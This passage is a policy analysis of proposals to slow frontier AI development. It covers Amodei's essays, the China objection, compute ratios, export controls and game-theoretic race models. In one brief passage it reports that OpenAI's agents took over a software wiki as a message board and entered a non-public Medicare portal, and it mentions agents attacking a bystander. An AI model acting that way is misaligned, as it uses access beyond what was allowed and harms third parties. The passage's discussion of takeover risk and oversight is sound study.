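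Many employees of these laboratories had already signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July. It had 1,134 signatures at its release and nearly 1,400 by mid-September, all from employees of frontier AI companies. Notebookcheck lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever among the signatories. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*.

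The letter called for less than the essay did. It urged the United States to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, and a person could sign without believing that a slowdown was already needed. The phrase "automated AI development" also suggests a focus on AI systems that do AI research, rather than on AI in general. Singer considers the verification tools essential but says the science behind them is young and nobody yet knows what is technically possible.

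According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories acknowledged that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. This is the argument from rivalry applied to companies, but it leads to a request for government action rather than a refusal to slow down. A government could hold all the companies in its country to the same rule. No such authority exists over the United States and China, so the same reasoning leads to a treaty if verification is possible and to continued racing if it isn't.

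Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, did not join. A month before the essay, he wrote that slowing American model releases "even by a month" could significantly endanger American leadership. His warning was about releases, which a company can delay while its research continues. If a month's delay is that dangerous, the American lead is very thin, and Amodei's rule would permit almost no slowing. Leicht says that if one major developer refuses to slow down, the world faces almost as much risk as before.

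### The objection that China would gain

In the same reply in which he said "whoever wins AI wins", Trump said that the United States could put up "guardrails", but complained of "very negative forces" who were warning about "things that won't happen". His claim about the dangers is separate from his claim about competition. Slowing down is pointless if the dangers are imaginary, whatever China does, but if they are real, the American lead does not remove them, and the question is how much of that lead to give up. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Bessent also cited the lead over China. Amodei quotes Bessent with approval, so the two agree that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, but Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to slow down a little and stay in first place.

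In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sides with Trump. Douglas makes a more detailed case for the same conclusion, although he accepts that Amodei could be right about the danger. He points out that smugglers get chips past the export controls, Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad, and spies can steal the models. The United States would also have to hold back before it knew whether China would do the same.

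Douglas is right that Amodei is making a bet. Its size depends on how quickly the United States could reverse it. American companies that slow down keep their chips, staff and models, and they could speed up again if Chinese models came too close. They would not recover the lost months, but the lead was meant to give them time to slow down. The bet becomes much more dangerous if Washington cannot see how close China is. A secret Chinese programme might then overtake the United States before anyone reacted, and with recursive self-improvement even a short delay in noticing could have serious consequences. Douglas's examples of smuggling and theft are arguments for better enforcement and security. They would be worrying however fast American companies moved, since a faster laboratory with poor security also has more to steal.

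### The objection that Anthropic should not decide

Other critics want restraint but distrust the person proposing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to go public, amid talk of a potential $30 trillion market. In a newsletter published the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he notes that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the share sale. OpenAI, by contrast, said it would not go public in 2026 while it worked on safety.

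A company in the lead could benefit from a common speed limit, because its rivals would find it harder to overtake. It could also benefit from export controls, which hold back Chinese competitors that give away their models. Anthropic wrote in an earlier policy paper that the task for the United States and its allies was largely "to avoid squandering our advantage", a goal that serves the company as well as the country. These interests don't make the proposal wrong, but they are a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to choose the limit and measure compliance.

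Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf says bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties on a bank that ignores them. METR cannot fine companies. An evaluator with a badge and a laptop could still discover and report a violation, which is more than outsiders can do now, but a company that invited inspectors in could presumably also ask them to leave. The arrangement would need a law to resemble bank supervision.

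### How dangerous a Chinese lead would be

Bauschard does not want the United States to stop on its own either, but he argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Different countries may lead in benchmark scores, cyberattack, robotics and the use of AI in factories. To justify alarm, someone would need to name an ability that one side has and the other cannot counter, and explain why that advantage would last beyond the next model release. Bauschard adds that, on available estimates, the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, though definitions of a data centre vary.

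The answers to these questions affect how much caution is justified. If the danger is that China could break into American weapons systems, the United States might protect itself by using its best models for cyber defence, even while training new models more slowly. If the danger is an intelligence explosion in a Chinese laboratory, better defences against today's attacks will help much less. It is unclear from Amodei's example of AI-driven drones which danger he has in mind.

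Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI will obey the state that built it. This is not quite fair, since the passage Bauschard quotes says that Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI and would be a military threat if they kept it. The passage is weaker where it contrasts these projects with American companies that are "carefully preventing" such risks. Amodei's main example is an American company whose agents attacked a bystander, and he tells every frontier developer to act as if the incident had been its own.

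The danger of provoking China counts more against the chip restrictions in Amodei's plan than against the slowdown. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed that American companies were close to AGI. Slowing those companies should reduce that fear. Cutting off China's access to chips at the same time could increase it, because Beijing might conclude that its position would only get worse.

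### The White House Accord and the second essay

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Amodei writes that it advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. He does not say that it limited the speed of development, and two months after his first essay he was still asking for a limit. An administration that wants to stay ahead can accept evaluators more easily than a speed limit, because evaluators observe a company's work without limiting it. Altman has warned that monitoring and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, also have significant costs, so even this oversight takes some time away from development.

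Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned to legislation in November. He proposed five principles for a federal law:

1. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. The models would undergo testing and auditing.
3. Embedded evaluators would work inside the companies.
4. Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law would provide for pacing the frontier more generally.

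The first three measures would give the public information about what companies are doing, and only the last two would slow them down. A Congress worried about China could therefore pass most of the list without slowing development. The information would also be useful later, because no government can enforce a limit on recursive self-improvement without knowing how much of a laboratory's research its models are doing.

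Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also holds that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits if it fails to take reasonable care. This partly answers Karpf, since a company that had to obey a statute and could still be sued would no longer be setting its own terms.

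According to Mowshowitz, Amodei responds to the question of China in his second essay by arguing that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei backs three bills, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, which would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. He also praises the White House for agreeing with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. His response is consistent with his first essay and has the same weakness. It depends on the size of the U.S. lead, and the precautions become riskier as that lead shrinks.

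Amodei again rejected a full stop, calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe development is possible. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In December he said that he would support a pause only if it was a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). Such a freeze would remove his worry about authoritarian states, but it would still delay the benefits he cited, the cures and economic growth that he expects from AI. His December position suggests that he would accept that delay if China could not exploit it.

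Mowshowitz supports the legislation but thinks that Anthropic's strategy undermines its purpose. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good safety practices and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy them. He admits that being in front speeds up the whole field, and says that the strategy works best from there but also works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz takes this last point as a reason for Anthropic not to race on safety and capabilities at once, since its progress on capabilities pushes others to speed up too. The disagreement resembles the one between countries, in that a company argues it must stay ahead to be a good influence.

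### What Americans say they want

Surveys can find large majorities both for caution and for staying ahead. In the spring of 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington research organisation, surveyed about 3,000 American adults. About four in five wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while roughly one in ten preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. About four in five also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so more than half of the sample must have given both answers.

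The question about safety rules mentioned a loss of speed but no rival who might benefit from it, and the one about leadership mentioned other countries but no risk. Supporters and opponents of pacing could therefore each quote the result that suited them. Neither question tested whether people would accept the trade in Amodei's rule, which gives up some of the American lead over China for more safety and keeps the rest. People who gave both answers might well accept it, but the survey doesn't show how many still would if the lead were only a few months.

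### The request to pause cryptography research

The New York Times reported that in early December 2026 the US National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their AI research on cryptography. The agency wanted a small team to carry out any further work in coordination with it. The companies had told the government that they had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and software updates secure, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

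In a joint statement on 5 December, the two companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

The request was much narrower than the slowdown Trump had rejected in September. It applied to one subject and two companies, and it was meant to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading rather than to give safety research time to catch up. An administration can want both rapid progress in American AI and secrecy for a few of its discoveries without contradiction. But the request shows that Washington does not think every pause helps China. Publishing a code-breaking method could help a rival more than a delay would.

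Shafi Goldwasser, a founder of modern cryptography, supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. She argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If Chinese researchers can find the same weaknesses with their own models, an American pause would give them time to find and use the flaws before defenders had replaced the vulnerable systems. Her argument is stronger than the general argument from rivalry because the work she wants to speed up is largely defensive. It is weaker where a system takes years to replace, because each new attack then adds to the danger long before anyone can install the repair.

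## What a slower pace would cost the United States against China

Amodei's rule treats the American lead as a number of months that the United States can use only once. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), published by Forethought, Parrack argues instead that the real American advantage is a compute lead of several years, which matters more than a lead of a few months in research. He assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks only how much it would harm national security. One example of the pacing he considers is a cap on the compute that laboratories use for research, while companies continue to deploy AI. He concludes that the harm to national security would be tolerable.

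### From chips to research speed

Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China, but a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. He estimates that this might make the American laboratory's research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The speedup is smaller than the compute advantage because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

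The two figures imply that speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, since the square root of 3.5 is 1.87. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. With equal labour, 3.5 times the compute gives 1.76 times the speed, which is nearly the same answer. But if AI systems did all the research, extra chips would also supply extra researchers. Both exponents would then apply to compute, and since they add up to one, the American laboratory would be 3.5 times as fast. This is why Parrack expects an advantage in compute to become more valuable as AI improves.

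The American laboratory could match its rival's research compute with 29 per cent of its own (1 ÷ 3.5), or double it with 57 per cent. Matching would roughly halve its speed, so a year's work would take about 23 months. Doubling would leave it about 1.4 times as fast as the rival, with 43 per cent of its chips free for safety, security and customers. If these figures are right, American companies could take most of the extra year that Amodei wants and still keep their lead, since slowing down does not use up an advantage in compute as it does a lead in months.

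Parrack makes a similar calculation for deployment. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine. If each country uses half a unit for research, the United States has 8.5 units left for deployment and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. If three American companies each used half a unit for research instead, they would use 1.5 units in total and the ratio would be 15 to 1.

Even without faster research, he writes, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China, enough to field several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. This comparison overstates the defence's advantage, because most American chips serve paying customers, many of them abroad, and the government could not easily redirect them in a crisis. The defenders would also have to find every weakness, since an attacker needs only one.

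### Setbacks and stolen weights

Parrack suspects that rushing saves less time than it appears to. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Its agents took over a German software wiki to use as a message board and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity. A laboratory working at a steadier pace might avoid such setbacks and finish no later.

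This argument applies only to mild pacing. A laboratory that loses three months of every twelve to setbacks makes nine months of progress a year, so a careful competitor running at 75 per cent of full speed can keep up. A laboratory that cut its research compute to its Chinese rival's level would run at about 53 per cent and fall well behind.

His argument about theft is stronger. He calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can distil American models, steal their weights or copy the methods behind them. The laboratories would probably need the government's help to keep out a determined state, and pacing would give them time. That time is useful only if they spend it on security, but some security work, such as vetting staff or rebuilding a data centre, takes months however much money a company has.

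Model weights are easier to guard than training methods. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts the Chinese model Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, and a company can limit how much data leaves its servers. It has less control over a better training method, which an employee can memorize. Anthropic clearly considers its methods worth protecting. When METR wrote its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

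### Three ways the advantage could fail

Parrack raises three objections to his own argument. China might pool its compute while American companies could not, export controls might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident.

By his own figures, the pooling of Chinese compute is a serious problem. If the leading Chinese laboratory holds less than 29 per cent of the country's compute, all of China's compute exceeds what the leading American laboratory has. The share could well be that low. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American laboratories with a changing group of dozens in China. But a pool would take chips away from Chinese companies' customers, and it would have to combine different kinds of chips at many sites. Washington would probably notice, and could then loosen the limits on American research or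 let American companies work together, which competition law now makes difficult.

How strict a cap can safely be depends on this case. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their compute, that auditors verify the disclosures, and that companies then move chips from capabilities research to other work. They estimate that capping this research at 15 per cent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. If three American companies split the nine American units equally, the cap would leave each with 0.45 units for research. That is slightly less than the 0.5 units available to a Chinese project that pooled half the country's compute, but well above what any Chinese company would have alone. Larsen and Dean think one year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want to use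 it to prepare a more durable policy.

If export controls failed and China's compute doubled, the American laboratory's compute edge would fall from 3.5 to 1.75, and its research would be only 1.3 times as fast as China's. China would need 3.5 times its present compute to remove the edge, assuming American compute did not grow. Anthropic has described a 2028 scenario in which Washington leaves loopholes open and Chinese companies use them to catch up with the frontier. A cap on research would not directly cause this, because American companies could keep buying chips. It might do so indirectly if investors pay for chips mainly because they expect better models. Larsen and Dean's plan reduces that danger by using the chips freed from research to serve customers, whose share of compute rises from 19 to 51 per cent in their example.

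For a while, the United States could reverse an accidental loss of its lead. A laboratory three months behind could return all its chips to research and, at 1.9 times its rival's speed, catch up in a little over three months. The danger, as with Amodei's plan, is that the United States would notice too late. METR had unusual access to a cooperative American company and still reported significant uncertainty about what the evidence meant. American intelligence would know much less about a secret Chinese project.

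### How far behind China is

Researchers measure the gap in months by finding when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. Epoch AI, a research group, uses an index that combines many benchmarks and finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. In November 2026 Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimated the American laboratories' lead at six to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the gap at up to nine months.

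The lag of open-weight models roughly indicates China's lag, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the frontier since January, or 8 points on its index. The frontier had been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate an 8-point gap would equal seven months. The frontier was therefore probably advancing faster than usual in early 2026, so the same gap in ability amounted to fewer months. On hacking and other cyber skills, Barry estimates that China's GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

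Estimates of the gap in percentages vary far more. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between the top American and Chinese models as almost completely closed, and Business Today (2026) gives the report's figure for March as 2.7 per cent. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6 per cent in June, down from 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state-run China Daily reported about 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). But on 8 December the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, 28 per cent below the 65 scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The scores come from the Chinese business site Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), which put the gap in January at only 4 points.

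Part of the change came from the test itself, because Artificial Analysis had given more weight to unpublished questions and complex tasks for AI agents, and Chinese models did worse on both. American companies had also released several strong models in quick succession. The best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one in little more than a month.

Old tests make any gap look small. A model that scores 95 is only 3 points behind one that scores 98, but it makes two and a half times as many mistakes. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) therefore warns against judging models from different years by one set of benchmarks. The gap also depends on when it is measured, because it shrinks whenever a Chinese company releases a big model. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July, a day after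 its announcement, while the best Chinese model in December ranked twelfth. The best current estimate of the gap seems to be six to nine months for released models, which leaves out any models the laboratories keep for themselves.

The measured gap has stayed far smaller than Parrack's estimate of speed implies. If American laboratories had worked 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones since the start of 2023, the gap would have grown by almost six months a year and would now be close to two years. Either the advantage in compute has not yet produced that much speed, or Chinese laboratories have made up the difference by borrowing from American ones.

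Parrack could accept the first explanation, since he expects compute to matter more as AI takes over research. That shift is recent, and Huxiu reports that Claude now leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development, up from under 1 per cent.

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how far behind China would be if the United States slowed down. They separate what China gets from its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers and distillation. They consider distillation especially important. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that one advantage of pacing at home is that Chinese companies would have less to copy. Nobody has measured the share of China's progress that comes from the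 United States well enough to say how much a US slowdown would also slow China.

### How much compute each country has

Estimates of compute also vary, and Parrack's is the highest of the four below. The last two columns show the results of applying his method to each estimate, assuming that both countries use half of China's total compute for research and that a single American laboratory's advantage shrinks in proportion to the national one.

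| Estimate | United States to China | Compute left for deployment | Research speed of the American laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrack, October 2026 | 9 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 1.9 times |
| Wang, November 2026 | 7 to 1 | 13 to 1 | 1.6 times |
| RAND, May 2025 | 6.4 to 1 | 12 to 1 | 1.6 times |
| AI Futures Project, for 2024 | 5 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 1.4 times |

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the United States' share of total compute at 77 per cent and China's at 12 per cent, including compute for research, training and deployment. The AI Futures Project counts advanced chips suitable for AI development and puts the shares at 75 and 15 per cent. It expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027, even with smuggling and more Chinese production. If Parrack and Wang are right, the American share has grown faster than the AI Futures Project expected. Some of the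 difference may come from definitions. For example, servers that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count towards China's total only if compute is assigned by user rather than by location.

The United States is ahead on all four estimates, but pacing is a greater disadvantage on the lower ones. At 5 to 1, the American laboratory would need 51 per cent of its compute, instead of 29 per cent, to match its Chinese rival.

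The choice of laboratories to compare matters even more. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI has computing power equivalent to 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek. By the square-root rule, OpenAI's research would be about six times as fast as DeepSeek's. Alibaba, which plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Kyle Chan of Brookings, is probably a much closer rival in compute. A sensible limit on American research would therefore be based on the Chinese company with the most compute, even if another company's models are better known.

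Lennart Heim of RAND argued earlier than Parrack that compute matters more than the gap between models. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, he expected China to catch up on benchmarks in 2025 and warned Washington not to overreact, because the United States would still have far more chips for deploying AI and trying new approaches.

### If algorithms matter more than chips

Parrack's argument would weaken if recent progress had little to do with compute, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*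 (2026), Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

His evidence includes several models with almost the same pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its developer trains it to solve problems and behave like an assistant. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly identical losses but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The later models' gains came mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and its developer rewards good results.

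Chinese companies could carry out a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Huxiu's ratio implies that DeepSeek has the equivalent of up to 50,000 B300 chips. Even if each chip performed only 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic speed for the older H100, 50,000 of them would finish the run in about two months. Chip shortages alone therefore can't prevent a large Chinese company from training a model of this size once it knows how.

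Finding out how to train a frontier model takes much more compute than the final training run, because a laboratory has to try many ideas that fail. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) shows that some innovations take large training runs to develop, while others, such as better ways to divide work between chips, need few operations but a large number of chips at once.

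Some ideas also show their value only at scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older network it replaced. In experiments of about 10¹⁵ operations, switching to the transformer was worth a 6-fold increase in compute. At 10¹⁷ it was worth 28-fold, and at the scale Google used when it introduced the transformer in 2017, an estimated 91-fold. A laboratory with few chips might have seen only a modest improvement. Kaplan can therefore be right both that algorithms produced most of the gains and that compute remains vital.

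Parrack's argument is weakest on what happens after the discovery. A rival who learns the method can use it without repeating the failed experiments, so an advantage in compute produces a lasting lead only if the results stay secret. Kaplan's statement therefore makes laboratory security more important to the case for pacing, and data centre size somewhat less important.

Statements from Anthropic also add to the doubts about limiting the size of single training runs. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company now recommends a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the one it supported before. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publicly that progress may speed up even if training runs do not grow, because AI is taking over research on algorithms.

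A limit on total research compute looks more promising. METR attributed 80 per cent of the recent acceleration of Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, after allowing for the fact that a company has reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive. If he is right, restricting research compute would slow a laboratory considerably even when its models do much of the research.

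Low training requirements would weaken an international agreement that relies on monitoring large clusters. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, worries that unmonitored clusters may already be big enough to be dangerous. Another user replied that Kaplan's figure covers most Claude models and that the most capable ones may well have taken more.

### Slowing the rival with export controls

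CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes export controls as half of a strategy to widen the gap in compute, with industrial policy and partnerships abroad as the other half.

In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred the sale to China of Nvidia's best AI chips, the A100 and H100. Nvidia then designed versions for Chinese customers with slower connections between chips. The department banned those a year later, and Nvidia replaced them with a weaker chip, the H20. In December 2024 the department also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which supplies AI chips with data.

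The Trump administration has gone back and forth on chip export limits. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025, then dropped a Biden administration plan to limit chip sales worldwide, and allowed H20 sales again in July. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. In November 2026 Amodei was still asking Congress for three bills to tighten the rules.

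The reasons for the controls have changed too. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Heim recalls that discussions in 2022 hardly mentioned frontier AI, which entered the debate in 2023. At first, officials could hope to stop China from training particular dangerous systems. Newer models also use a great deal of compute to reason at length before they answer. Contrary Research says a complex task can take more than 100 times as much compute as an ordinary answer. A chip shortage therefore limits how widely China can use AI as well as how fast it can develop it. Chris Miller, Heim's fellow guest, observes that this makes the controls more about economic productivity than about specific military uses.

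There is good evidence that export controls constrain Chinese AI companies. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60 per cent more expensive for them. A fixed budget then buys 62.5 per cent as much compute, and by the square-root rule research runs at 79 per cent of the speed it otherwise would. Ahmed lists export controls among the causes of China's growing lag. Huxiu reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task in Artificial Analysis's tests and scored 42, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored 57. The price difference is consistent with the controls making compute more expensive, but less efficient models could also explain it.

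But the controls account for only part of the American advantage. If Chinese companies could buy 1.6 times as many chips with the same money, the 9 to 1 advantage would shrink to 5.6 to 1. The rest comes from American companies spending more, and Chan names both limited capital and the controls as constraints on Chinese laboratories. The calculation understates the effect of the controls if Chinese companies would spend more once they could buy good chips, which seems likely for the richest of them.

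Critics say that the controls help China in the long run by forcing it to build its own chip industry. Chinese AI companies that would have preferred Nvidia's chips buy from Huawei instead, which gives Huawei revenue and its engineers experience. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent. He has a commercial interest, but the controls do send customers to Huawei. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attributes the policy partly to the belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins. Without that belief, delaying China by a few months hardly seems worth creating a competitor to Nvidia.

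Beijing was already paying for self-sufficiency in chips in 2014, eight years before the first export controls, so the controls can't have caused the whole effort. Chinese production has also been less independent than it looked. Heim describes a "secret pipeline" of chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, to China. Limits on chip-making equipment make it harder for Chinese factories to meet the demand that limits on chips create, which counters the effect critics fear.

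The controls raise the price of compute for China immediately, whereas their drawback, a competitive Chinese chip industry, would take years to develop. They therefore make the most sense to people who expect the decisive period in AI to come soon. If American companies slow down, they postpone that period, and each year of delay gives Chinese chip makers another year to catch up. The longer the delay, the less the United States can count on its current lead in compute.

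## What mathematical models of an AI race show

Estimates of compute suggest how much delay the United States could tolerate if China carried on at full speed. Whether China would carry on depends on what it stands to gain and what it expects the United States to do. Game theorists study this kind of problem by listing the players, their choices and the payoff each player gets from every combination of choices. They then look for an equilibrium, a combination in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice.

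### A small game with invented numbers

Suppose two countries each choose to race or to pause. If both pause, each gets 0. If only one races, it gains W and the other loses W, but there is a probability p of a catastrophe in which each also loses L. If both race, neither gains or loses W, and the probability of catastrophe is q.

If the rival pauses, a country gets W − pL by racing and 0 by pausing, so racing is better when W is greater than pL. If the rival races, the country gets −qL by racing and −W − pL by pausing, so racing is better when W is greater than (q − p)L. The table shows one country's payoffs when W is 10 and p is 5 per cent.

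| q | L | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 100 | 0 | 5 | −15 | −7 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 7% | 300 | 0 | −5 | −25 | −21 | Do what the rival does |
| 10% | 300 | 0 | −5 | −25 | −30 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

With a loss of 100, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries race and end up with −7 each, instead of the 0 they would get if both paused. Tripling the loss turns it into a coordination game (a stag hunt). Racing alone is now worse than pausing together, so a country will pause if it trusts its rival to do the same. If it expects its rival to race, it will race too, because racing gives it −21 and pausing gives it −25.

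Only q changes between the last two rows. A country whose rival is racing faces a 5 per cent risk even if it pauses, and its own racing would add q − p to that risk. When q − p is two percentage points, the added risk is an expected loss of 6 (2 per cent of 300), which is less than the 10 the country would lose by letting its rival win. When it is five points, the expected loss is 15, and pausing is the better choice even if the rival keeps racing. The case for an American pause that China does not join therefore has to show that a second racer adds a lot to the danger, as well as that racing is dangerous.

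*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses a similar game in which only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 per cent chance of it is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A side never gains by pausing alone unless catastrophe is certain, because a second racer adds no risk. This changes if the loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe.

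### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race. Several teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

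A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team does not care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. If they know nobody's capability, not even their own, they all choose the same safety level. A small cut in safety makes a team more likely to win, but it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where that team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at a safety level of µ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. That figure falls as the number of teams grows, because each is less likely to win anyway and so has less to lose by being careless, and it falls as enmity grows, because each has more to gain from beating the others.

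If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes just enough risk to keep the runner-up from trying to overtake it. For example, if the leader is 0.4 ahead and enmity is at its maximum, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The runner-up could match the leader's score only by taking no precautions, which would mean certain disaster, so it has no reason to try. But the leader's own AI still has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

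These are the chances of disaster that the paper's formulas give when µ is 2:

| | No information | Each knows its own capability | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows nothing has to plan for the average case, while a team that learns that it is weak, or that a rival is just behind it, has a reason to cut corners on safety. Extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a weak team is then unlikely to win. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

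However, the payoffs in this model favour recklessness. At maximum enmity, a disaster is no worse than losing to a rival, which rules out the view that human extinction would be far worse than Chinese or American dominance.

### Are we Doomed to an AI Race?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* removes that restriction. In its model, two states, a front-runner and a laggard, each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The winner has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system if it raced, and no chance if it paused. The 15 per cent is a rough figure based on surveys of AI researchers, many of whom put the chance of a disaster on this scale at 10 per cent or more.

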